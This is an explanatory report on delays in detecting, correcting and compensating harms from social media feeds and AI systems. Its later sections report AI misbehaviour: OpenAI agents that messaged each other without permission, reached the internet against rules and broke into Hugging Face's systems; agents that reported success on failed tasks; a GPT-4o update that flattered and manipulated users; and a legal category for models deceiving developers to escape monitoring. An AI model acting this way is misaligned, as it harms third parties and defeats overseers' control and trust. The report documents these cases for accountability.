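Engagement ranking remains the default, so a teenager who ignores the prompts will keep the algorithmic feed. The experience with "Take a Break" suggests that many will ignore them. The settlement therefore limits how long children see the ranked feed more than it changes what the algorithm promotes. The time limit will mainly affect heavy users. Gallup found in 2023 that American teenagers spent an average of just under an hour a day on Instagram.

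Meta has to do more to check ages than platforms have typically done in Australia. It has a year to introduce checks, and those supplied by outside companies may misclassify no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds as adults. If Meta has not checked a new user's age after 14 days, it must treat that user as a teenager. An independent auditor will report to the states, which can enforce the terms in court.

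If the other platforms adopt similar terms, the time limit falls to an hour a day on each app, the two-hour total stays the same, and the night block grows to nine hours. If they don't, teenagers whom Meta turns away could move to a rival with longer limits. That may be why Meta publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to join, even though their joining could cost it $5 billion.

### How long correction took

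Here, a correction counts as binding once a law or court order requires platforms to change what users can see or do. Company promises and general duties to manage risk don't count. The period measured starts with the earliest evidence specific enough to act on.

| Harm | First evidence | First binding correction outside China | Lag | Redress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's use | Instagram's internal research, 2019 | British rules for children's feeds, July 2025 | About 6 years | Some damages and settlements; most of the money goes to states |
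| Political content | Facebook's internal figures on extremist groups, 2016 | EU right to a feed without profiling, August 2023 | About 7 years | None |
| Incitement to violence | Warnings about Myanmar, 2013 | German deadlines for removing illegal posts, January 2018 | About 5 years; none in Myanmar | None for the Rohingya |

China acted earlier with rules, in force since March 2022, that require services to let users switch off algorithmic recommendations and forbid algorithms that lead children into addiction. The same rules require platforms to promote official values, so they are also a tool of political control.

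The lag for children depends heavily on the dates chosen. Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to keep material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders away from children. That duty began nearly eight years after Molly Russell's death in November 2017. The lag falls to about four years if the EU's feed option, which children can also use, counts as the first correction for them. Both lags are longer than the median of three years from first report to withdrawal for medicines launched after 1960.

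In Britain, much of the delay came from deciding what to do. The government proposed legislation in April 2019, it became law in October 2023, and the duties to protect children took effect 21 months later. For political content, secrecy accounts for more of the delay, because the public learned of Facebook's 2016 figures only in 2020. The EU's eventual correction may not help much, since a chronological feed showed people more untrustworthy news in the experiment on Facebook.

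Germany moved fastest because it did not have to settle what algorithms do. Its law required large platforms to remove plainly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, regardless of how the posts had been promoted. But Germany was responding to hatred at home, so the five-year lag between the warnings from Myanmar and the law does not mean that the warnings produced it.

### Who received compensation

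The young woman in Los Angeles won damages because she could link her own injuries to particular products. The states' settlement pays governments, which may spend the money on crisis lines, after-school programmes and school grants. Children who developed an eating disorder or depression receive no money from it directly. They and school districts can still sue, but the settlement gives them no new right to do so.

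The Rohingya have received no compensation from Meta. Refugees sued the company in California in December 2021 for more than $150 billion, and a federal judge dismissed the case. Amnesty International reported that Meta also refused to fund a $1 million education project in refugee camps in Bangladesh. People whose political feeds became angrier have also received nothing, and it is hard to see how a court would calculate their loss.

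So redress went mainly to places with strong courts and well-funded public lawyers, rather than to the people who suffered the gravest harm.

### Why it took so long

Engagement ranking makes money. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, according to Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states*. The settlement's guaranteed payments average $1.2 billion a year, or a little over two days of 2025 revenue. The states had sought roughly $200 billion, according to Calvert's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026). Penalties of this size might not outweigh the profit from delay, although the lost teenage screen time could cost Meta more than the payments.

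American law also protected the companies. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. In 2019 a federal appeals court applied it even to Facebook's algorithmic recommendations. Lawyers for young users responded by suing over the design of the apps instead of their content. In November 2023 Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Section 230 barred their claims over the lack of time limits and night-time blocks, but she let other claims proceed. Meta has now agreed to add both features in a settlement, though a plaintiff might not have won them in court.

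The US Constitution also makes it difficult for a state to require a fairer ranking of political content, because the Supreme Court indicated in 2024 that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders posts.

Because the science was disputed, companies had a respectable reason to wait. The states alleged in their complaint that Meta's staff had proposed a permanent ban on cosmetic surgery filters, and that Zuckerberg rejected it in April 2020, citing demand for the filters and a lack of data showing harm. Meta could have collected much of that data itself. Meta disputed the states' allegations, but if this one is accurate, more than six years passed between Zuckerberg's decision and the judgment that ended teenagers' access to the filters.

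### Researchers' access to data

Outsiders had fewer ways to gather such data as public concern grew. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising through a browser extension that volunteers had installed. Facebook cited its privacy agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission, but a commission official replied that the agreement did not require Facebook to disable the accounts.

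In 2023 Twitter ended free access to its data interface and began charging from about $42,000 a month upwards for packages large enough for many research projects. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to see which public posts were spreading, less than three months before an American presidential election. Meta offered a replacement to academics and non-profit groups but excluded most news organisations.

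Privacy is a legitimate concern, but it does not explain the loss of CrowdTangle, which tracked public posts. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users, began with an academic's app. The recent agreement with the states includes $459 million to settle claims from it.

The Digital Services Act lets researchers ask platforms for data that is already public and, since October 2025, apply for internal data through a national regulator. To get internal data, they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to keep the data secure and be studying a systemic risk in the EU. The platform can object that releasing the data would endanger security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides.

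Platforms have been slow to comply even with the rules on public data. In October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok over researchers' access, as Slaughter and May notes, and in December it fined X. The law gives researchers data but no power to change people's feeds, so they need a platform's cooperation, or their own software, to run experiments like those on Facebook and X.

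### When a fast response is wrong

Some researchers worry more that society reacts too hastily to new technology than too slowly. Amy Orben, in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), argues that each new medium sets off much the same sequence. Parents and commentators become alarmed, and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists have little theory to carry over from the last technology, so they start again from nothing. Before they reach a conclusion, another technology arrives and attention shifts to it. Orben cites a 1941 study that judged more than half of the children examined to be severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas.

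People have sometimes acted quickly on such warnings. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham claimed that comic books turned children into delinquents. The Senate held hearings, and by the end of the year publishers had adopted a code that restricted crime and horror stories for decades. In 2012 the historian Carol Tilley used Wertham's own papers to show that he had altered and exaggerated his evidence.

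Past panics are good evidence that public alarm is unreliable, but they are weak evidence that feeds are harmless. Lists of unfounded panics, like lists of ignored warnings, include only cases chosen for their outcome. Feeds also adapt to each user, which radio serials did not. In 2025, Orben and J. Nathan Matias argued in *Science* that research on digital harms is too slow and that authorities should sometimes act on less certain evidence.

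More than 140 academics and other experts signed a letter in October 2024 calling an Australian age limit for social media too blunt. They feared that it would cut children off from friends and support while giving platforms less reason to make their services safe for children. The early survey supports them on one point, since parents became less aware of what their children were doing. In The Straits Times' *Australia defends teen social media ban after study shows most still online*, a government minister compared the ban to minimum drinking ages, which people also break. This is a reasonable reply to the complaint about compliance. But the best evidence for drinking ages came from American states that changed them at different times, which let researchers compare young people under different rules. Australia applied its ban everywhere on the same day, so researchers there will find it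 harder to learn whether it works.

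## How harms from AI systems come to notice

The public learned what Meta knew about teenagers mostly from a leak and from lawsuits. Harms from newer AI systems become known through news coverage, databases built from it, users' posts and, since 2025, reports that some developers must send to regulators. All of these sources leave out many harms.

### From one user to a public record

An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, deleted a user's entire home directory, the folder that holds a person's files, while the user was away. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) found the story on the discussion site Reddit and describe it in *Move Fast and Mend Things*. If the user had restored a backup and said nothing, the public would have had no record of it.

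Harm caused by an AI agent usually enters an incident database only if a journalist thinks it worth reporting, a volunteer submits the article and an editor accepts it. The agent's developer might learn of the harm from a complaint, but it could keep the complaint to itself unless the harm was grave enough to fall under a reporting law.

Many harms go unreported because the victim doesn't know anything went wrong. Reddit users have described agents that reported success on tasks they had failed. A job applicant may never learn that software rejected her, and if she does, she may not find out who made it. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) looked at recorded incidents that harmed people who met an AI system only because they were doing something else, such as applying for a job. In 32% of these incidents, nobody could identify the developer.

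### Databases built from the news

Volunteers and editors have been adding to the AI Incident Database since 2019. It defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that involves an AI system. Contributors submit published articles, nearly all in English, and need only a plausible argument that harm occurred. Editors group articles about the same event into one incident.

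The AIID held just over 400 incidents when *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* described it in 2023, and 962 when Richards and colleagues downloaded it in March 2025. Rowe and colleagues gave a total of over 1,600 "reports" in 2026, but they presumably meant incidents, because the database already held 4,743 reports in 2025.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to find and sort stories from international news outlets. It has catalogued over 17,000 incidents, about ten times as many as the AIID, probably because software can process far more news than volunteers can. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if it caused harm, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of human rights, and as a hazard if it could plausibly lead to such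 harm.

The AIID's incident count rose by two-thirds between March 2025 and March 2026, but this does not show that AI became more dangerous to use. If use doubled over the same period, the number of incidents per use fell by about a sixth. There is no measure of AI use comparable to the airlines' count of boardings. Companies occasionally publish user numbers, but it isn't obvious what to count, because a request for a recipe and a night's unsupervised work by an agent are both uses of AI, with very different opportunities for harm.

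The number of recorded incidents also depends on what interests journalists and how thoroughly volunteers search. Surprising or controversial failures get more coverage than familiar ones. The AIID's most active submitters have been its own editors, and one of them told Richards and colleagues that they stopped searching for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing or when they ran out of time. The count could therefore fall because reporters lost interest or an editor left, even if harms were no less common.

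### Who responds to an incident

The founder of the AI Incident Database hoped developers would learn from each other's failures, as airlines do. News articles rarely contain enough technical detail for that, so in 2023 the editors began tagging official responses from the companies responsible. Richards and colleagues sorted all 962 incidents in the database by who was harmed and who had built or run the system. They then read the 638 reports on the 48 incidents that had at least one tagged response.

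The editors had wanted public acknowledgements that developers or operators volunteered, but only five of the 163 tagged responses were of this kind. Most of the others were reactions from victims and legislators, or replies to journalists in which spokespeople often blamed a supplier or the user. Even among the five, none included a useful account of what the company had learned. For example, after its chatbot Tay began posting racist tweets, Microsoft published a blog post promising to improve the technology.

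Companies were no more likely to respond when it was known who was responsible. Incidents in which one organisation built and ran the system made up 45% of the database but only 33% of incidents with responses. Incidents in which both the builder and the operator were unknown made up 9% of the database and 29% of incidents with responses. Most of these involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. When fake nude images of girls circulated at a New Jersey high school in 2023, parents, police and members of Congress reacted, and the AIID lists 21 responses.

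The 29% figure doesn't show that anonymous wrongdoers are easier to hold to account. It represents only about 14 incidents, and the responses came largely from people demanding action because there was no company to answer them. The database also records public statements, so a company that quietly fixed a fault would appear not to have responded. The study is good evidence that companies seldom explain their failures publicly, but weak evidence of how often they correct them.

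Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that companies take harm to organisations more seriously than harm to users. Microsoft responded to the Tay chatbot incident with a blog post, but it opened a formal investigation within a month when one of its products harmed another organisation. In the typical cases where another business had deployed a large technology company's language model, the researchers found no response from the technology company.

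### Finding harm in Reddit posts

Rowe and her colleagues, most of whom work at Google, tried to find harms without waiting for journalists to report them. They collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums, dated January 2025 to June 2026. A language model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, picked out about 575,000 that described harm from AI or distress about it. The model summarised each post, extracted the specific complaints and merged similar ones until about 43,000 remained. It arranged the 20,000 most common complaints into 12 broad categories with 47 narrower ones, then sorted the posts into them.

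The categories include some that experts' lists had missed, such as grief when a company changes or withdraws a chatbot that people have become attached to. The largest category by far was user frustration, which applied to 45% of posts. Many of those posts also described a more serious harm, but others were routine complaints about a product, so the 575,000 figure is not a count of injuries.

To test the first step, two researchers read 50 posts that the model had selected and 50 that it had rejected. Of the selected posts, 35 (70%) concerned harm from AI. Only one of the rejected posts did, so the model had found 97% of the harm posts in the sample.

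The 97% is probably too high. The sample contained equal numbers of selected and rejected posts, but in the full collection the rejected posts outnumber the selected ones by about nine to one. If one in 50 rejected posts was wrongly rejected in the full collection, as in the sample, the model missed about 100,000 harm posts and found only about 80% of the total. Both percentages are very uncertain because they depend on a single missed post in the sample.

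The sorting seems more accurate. In a sample of 60 posts, the researchers judged 89% of the model's labels correct. But they agreed with each other on only 72% of the posts when working separately, so the right label is often debatable.

Rowe and colleagues claim that their method shortens detection "from months to days". Their best example is the grief over withdrawn chatbots. Posts about it surged within days when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, and again when OpenAI retired the model permanently in February 2026. The researchers base their claim on how soon the posts appeared and do not compare those dates with when news databases recorded the same harms. They also built their categories from all 18 months of posts, which nobody could have done in August 2025. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back after the first wave of complaints, so it had already noticed them.

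Detection within days may well be realistic for a sudden change that upsets many people at once, but it is harder to say how well the method would detect a harm that grows slowly. The researchers chose the 1,000 forums by their share of harm posts in May and June 2026, the last two months of the period. This favours forums where complaints had recently increased, so some of the reported growth may come from the selection.

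### What developers must report

A legal duty to report incidents can reveal failures that only the company knows about. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California has since joined them, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. The United States has no equivalent federal law, a gap that California's governor complained about in a statement in Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

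| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | In force since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Rules for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
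| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of similar models | 72 hours, according to the governor's office when she signed it | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU's definition is broader. DLA Piper (2025) quotes it as covering incidents that "directly or indirectly" lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. The law firm notes that many of these terms are vague. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, developers who follow the code for general-purpose models must also report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. They must analyse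 the root cause and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

California requires reports of a "critical safety incident", and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that New York and Illinois define the term identically. It has four categories:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this results in death or injury;
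- a catastrophic risk materialises, such as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage;
- the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury;
- the model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The first three leave out near misses. Arnold and Llerena doubt that even the fourth covered the best-known incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer might have to investigate for weeks to learn whether its agents had been deceptive or had shown a greater risk of catastrophe, which is the kind of information an incident report is meant to produce.

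OpenAI disclosed the break-in to the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the EU's rules covered the break-in but might not cover future incidents.

The EU code and California law define reportable incidents differently. If someone died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, a developer following the EU code would have ten days to report a reasonable suspicion that its model had contributed. In California the death would probably not have to be reported, because nobody had stolen the model or lost control of it.

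California may lower its threshold for reporting AI incidents. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom asked for advice on adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting proposals, published on 18 November, would expand incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

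The public will see little of what developers report in California, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the text on CounselStack. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary that combines the incidents and removes names, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). Secrecy may make companies more candid, as it did pilots. But NASA also sends warnings and lessons from pilots' reports back to the industry, while other developers would not learn what to fix from an annual total.

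Reporting deadlines of a few days are short compared with the years it took to correct earlier harms, but they generally start when the company becomes aware of an incident, so they don't shorten the time it takes to notice one. The EU's code tries to address this by requiring companies that sign it to watch the media, research papers and incident databases, and to give users a way to report problems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). To that extent, the legal system also relies on journalists and volunteers.

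### Why chatbots are harder to audit than feeds

Outside researchers could study Twitter's algorithm without the company's help because most posts were public and they could record what the algorithm showed to volunteers. Chatbots are harder to study this way. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, points out in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026) that only the user and the company can see a conversation. Researchers have to ask users to donate their conversations, which is slow.

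The people who agree to share their chatbot conversations are also unlikely to be typical. Someone who has told a chatbot a medical secret has a good reason to refuse, and a person whose delusions a chatbot has encouraged may see nothing wrong with the conversation.

Auditors can talk to a chatbot themselves, but its replies depend on what the user has said before, sometimes over months, and can differ even when two people type the same words. A ten-minute test may show that a chatbot refuses to discuss methods of suicide, but not what it does in the third month of an intimate friendship with a user.

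OpenAI can search all of ChatGPT's conversations, and in October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be more than a million people. Outsiders can't check that figure or judge whether OpenAI's definition of attachment is sensible. Belli argues that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 have the same weakness, since both rely mainly on companies to choose their own tests and report the results.

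### Harms that nobody reports as incidents

Some harms involve no single event that could be recorded as an incident. A person can rely on a chatbot a little more each month without anything going wrong on a particular day. Rowe and colleagues found posts about addiction and dependence, but the people who wrote them had already recognised the problem. More than 70% of the posts in the study concerned harm to the person writing, and very few concerned harms to society as a whole, such as the concentration of power.

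Harm can also come from several systems that all work as intended. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, describe how pricing algorithms at German petrol stations began reacting to one another, and prices rose although nobody had agreed to raise them. They criticise the EU's draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that an incident involves one system and one occurrence. A driver who pays a few cents too much has no incident to report, though the total cost to drivers may be large.

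Lost skills are especially easy to miss because the technology can hide the loss for as long as it works. A 2025 study examined doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to help them spot growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22% of patients, compared with 28% before the AI was introduced. The doctors may have become less attentive, but the study was not randomised, so other changes at the clinics could explain the drop.

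No single patient could have discovered the decline in detection rates, because doctors also missed some growths before they had AI. The researchers could see it only because the clinics had detection rates from before the AI arrived. Few occupations measure skill so carefully, and once nearly everyone uses AI, it will be too late to record how well people worked without it.

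## How quickly particular AI harms have been corrected

Some AI failures are much easier to notice than a doctor's lost skill, and companies have corrected a few of them within days. Four cases, followed here up to December 2026, partly support the plausible generalisation that a company can quickly correct a fault in its own product, while harms that involve many companies and users take years to correct. But the cases also include faults inside a single company that took months to become known.

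### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see from user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

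The sycophancy fault in GPT‑4o lasted about five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so total exposure was at most about seven million user-years. Facebook's delay over the angry reaction led to at least six billion user-years of exposure. The two harms are not equally bad per person, but the difference gives an idea of how much harm a quick rollback can prevent.

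OpenAI's early explanation was that it had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them rewarded the model in training for answers that earned a thumbs-up. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so this probably encouraged flattery, and together the changes weakened the main training signal that had been limiting it. Engagement ranking is similar, since in both cases a company trained software on what users responded to, and the software produced more of it than the company wanted.

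OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small number of users both gave good results. But none of the tests before release measured flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The user trial was also a poor check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that the training had rewarded. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

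Before the public failure, OpenAI's published rules for its models had a section against flattery, as Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025). OpenAI learned mostly about its own procedures from the failure. It promised to test for flattery before each release and to let concerns about a model's personality block a release even when quantitative results looked good.

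Restoring the earlier version did not make GPT-4o harmless. The Decoder reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later acknowledged that the model was "causing some users harm that they really didn't want". OpenAI briefly withdrew it in August 2025, then permanently removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, including some against the removal. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, but The Decoder estimates that this could be hundreds of thousands of people. Software developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

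OpenAI withdrew the update after five days but did not remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT until 21 months after its launch there in May 2024. The update was easy to reverse because OpenAI had a recent version to go back to and users had not had time to grow attached to the new one. By 2026, some users had built romantic relationships with GPT-4o. Collingridge was thinking of factories and power stations when he described how technologies become hard to change, but users' attachment made GPT-4o hard to remove in a similar way.

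### Chatbots and young or vulnerable users

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old boy, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship and contributed to his death. In September 2025 a Colorado family sued the same company over the death of a 13-year-old girl nearly two years earlier, in November 2023.

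The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking. OpenAI denied liability and argued that he had misused the product. Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the flattering update. The version that OpenAI restored at the end of that month was presumably much the same as the one he had used, so if his parents are right, it was already dangerous for some people.

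By February 2026 OpenAI faced eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's overly affirming answers had contributed to suicides and mental health crises, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026). In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. The settlements gave the families redress without a court deciding whether the chatbots had caused the deaths. At Molly Russell's inquest, by contrast, the coroner made a finding about the cause of her death but could not award damages.

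A chatbot's part in a child's death may be easier to examine than a social media feed's, because relatives can sometimes find the whole conversation on a phone. But the conversation can't show what the child would have done without the chatbot, and children who are already lonely or depressed may be more likely to talk to one.

Companies and legislators acted before there was proof. Character.AI announced new safeguards on the day Garcia's lawsuit became public, and in November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about five weeks after the Raines sued it. Biometric Update's *ChatGPT launches parental controls* quotes a child safety advocate who called the controls "just one piece of the puzzle".

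California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be children that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. A person injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 in damages per violation, so the law provides some redress as well as correction.

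The law took effect about 26 months after the Colorado girl's death and less than 15 months after Garcia's lawsuit. The first binding rules outside China for children's social media feeds came about six years after Instagram's internal research. Legislators may have moved faster this time because they had just spent years arguing about social media. The deaths were also specific events that the parents could testify about, whereas nobody could point to the moment when a feed made a teenager unhappy.

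OpenAI announced a more complete correction in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* on 18 August 2026. The company now moves users into a teenage version of ChatGPT if they give an age between 13 and 17, or if its software estimates they are under 18. In this version the chatbot is supposed to avoid romantic language, avoid encouraging emotional dependence and never imply it has feelings. It also reminds teenagers to take breaks. Parents who link their accounts can set quiet hours and receive warnings in some high-risk situations, which now include signs of an eating disorder.

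Concern continued after the launch. NBC Palm Springs (2026) carried a CNN report about a 17-year-old in Massachusetts whose mother and brother had died. Prosecutors said that before the deaths he had discussed with ChatGPT ideas or fantasies about killing relatives. That claim does not establish that the chatbot influenced anyone. OpenAI's head of youth and families said of such cases that "any one of these instances is too many".

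Instagram had introduced its own teen accounts in September 2024. It made teenagers' profiles private, restricted who could message them, limited sensitive content and silenced notifications at night. Users under 16 needed a parent's permission to loosen these settings. Instagram was mostly limiting contact with other people and their posts, while OpenAI has to control what its own product writes and can't review the replies in advance.

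OpenAI introduced a product for teenagers considerably faster than Instagram did. Instagram introduced teen accounts almost 14 years after it opened to the public and five years after its researchers wrote about teenage girls and body image. OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens less than four years after ChatGPT and 16 months after Adam Raine's death.

How quickly a company introduces such accounts is weak evidence of whether they work. In September 2025 Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, and a group of researchers reported that they had tested 47 safety features for teenagers on Instagram and judged 30 of them ineffective or no longer available. Meta called the report misleading. But the states evidently thought Meta's voluntary measures inadequate, because their 2026 settlement added time limits and outside audits. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* notes that a New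 Mexico court also ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers that August.

OpenAI has begun publishing its own tests of how its models answer teenagers on subjects such as self-harm. TechRepublic reports that the company also accepts that its automated systems can make mistakes. If the software mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult, the teenager will lose the protections altogether, which is more serious than the annoyance to an adult mistaken for a teenager. Meta's settlement limits the rate at which teenagers are mistaken for adults to 3% for checks by outside companies.

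### Sexual images of real people

Tools that make fake sexual images of real people became popular in 2017, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In June 2019 the creator of DeepNude, an app that digitally undressed women in photographs, withdrew it about a day after journalists reported on it. The withdrawal was faster than OpenAI's rollback but achieved almost nothing, because people had already copied the program and others built replacements. People have since downloaded pornographic deepfake apps hundreds of millions of times.

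Late in December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly. X restricted the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026, and five days later said Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and did not check whether the people shown had consented, so the number of victims is uncertain.

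X took about three weeks to stop most of the public abuse. But in early February, Reuters reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and colleagues and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied in 45 of 55 attempts in the first round, although its public account on X was no longer producing such images in large numbers.

International outrage over Grok, whose images included one of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini, helped persuade the European Union to ban the whole category of tools that make sexualized deepfakes, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a Politico report. The European Parliament approved the ban on 16 June 2026, according to N1's *EU zabranio 'deepfake' pornografiju* (2026). Sergey Lagodinsky, one of the members behind it, told Entrevue that he wanted to ban the technology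 itself instead of reprimanding platforms.

The EU ban on nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It forbids companies to sell or provide AI systems for making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. It also covers general systems, such as Grok, if they lack adequate safeguards against this use. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

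The ban came eleven months after the height of the Grok episode, but about nine years after the first popular tools appeared. Schoolgirls had been finding fake nude pictures of themselves online for years before one of a deputy prime minister appeared. As with the 737 MAX, a second, more visible failure forced a decision that earlier evidence had not.

Enforcement of the ban has barely begun. On its first day, a German think tank, Agora Digitale Transformation, found that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular undressing websites. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed regulators for the AI Act 15 months after the deadline, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. The Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated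 nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission will accept comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

It is too soon to judge the law after one day. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted by Entrevue, expects it at least to make large companies think harder about safeguards. That seems reasonable, because large companies have turnover to lose and regulators can contact them. The operators of small undressing sites are often anonymous and outside the EU, so 81 members of the European Parliament want the Commission to investigate the app stores, platforms and advertisers that help people find these sites.

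Victims can complain to regulators or go directly to court under the new EU rules. Michael McNamara, who co-led the European Parliament's work on the package, said victims had been left alone to seek legal protection for too long. Lawsuits have done little to stop the images from spreading. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, sued for damages in 2024 over pornographic deepfakes of her, but other fake pictures of her continued to circulate. Since May 2026 an American law has required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request, but the victim has to find the image first.

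### AI agents that entered outside systems

OpenAI's agents were communicating with one another without permission two months before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message to 12 May 2026, during a training run. Late that month, an internal team noticed some of this activity and that agents had reached the internet when they were not supposed to.

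The people who later needed those observations did not learn how significant they were. On 5 July, after agent activity had caused an outage, OpenAI's security team opened an incident, closed the weakness it had found and arranged to rebuild the affected service. The company then restarted its cybersecurity tests. The service was running again by 8 July, and agents regained access to the internet that day. They broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and extended their access over the next two days.

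Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July led to an investigation, which on 20 July connected the agents to the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face and made its involvement public by 21 July. Hugging Face waited about ten days to learn who had attacked it, which is quick by the standards of most harms. The more damaging delay was the six weeks between the internal team's observations and the attack, when OpenAI could have prevented it. NASA made a similar mistake after foam struck the shuttle Atlantis.

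Other organisations waited longer. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reported the first disclosures under a new OpenAI framework on 17 September. A month later, the company published four more cases, all from June, and rated two of them "critical" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI had discovered three of the four only in August or September. *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (Financiarul, 2026) reports that the company's list then contained 19 incidents, most from May or June.

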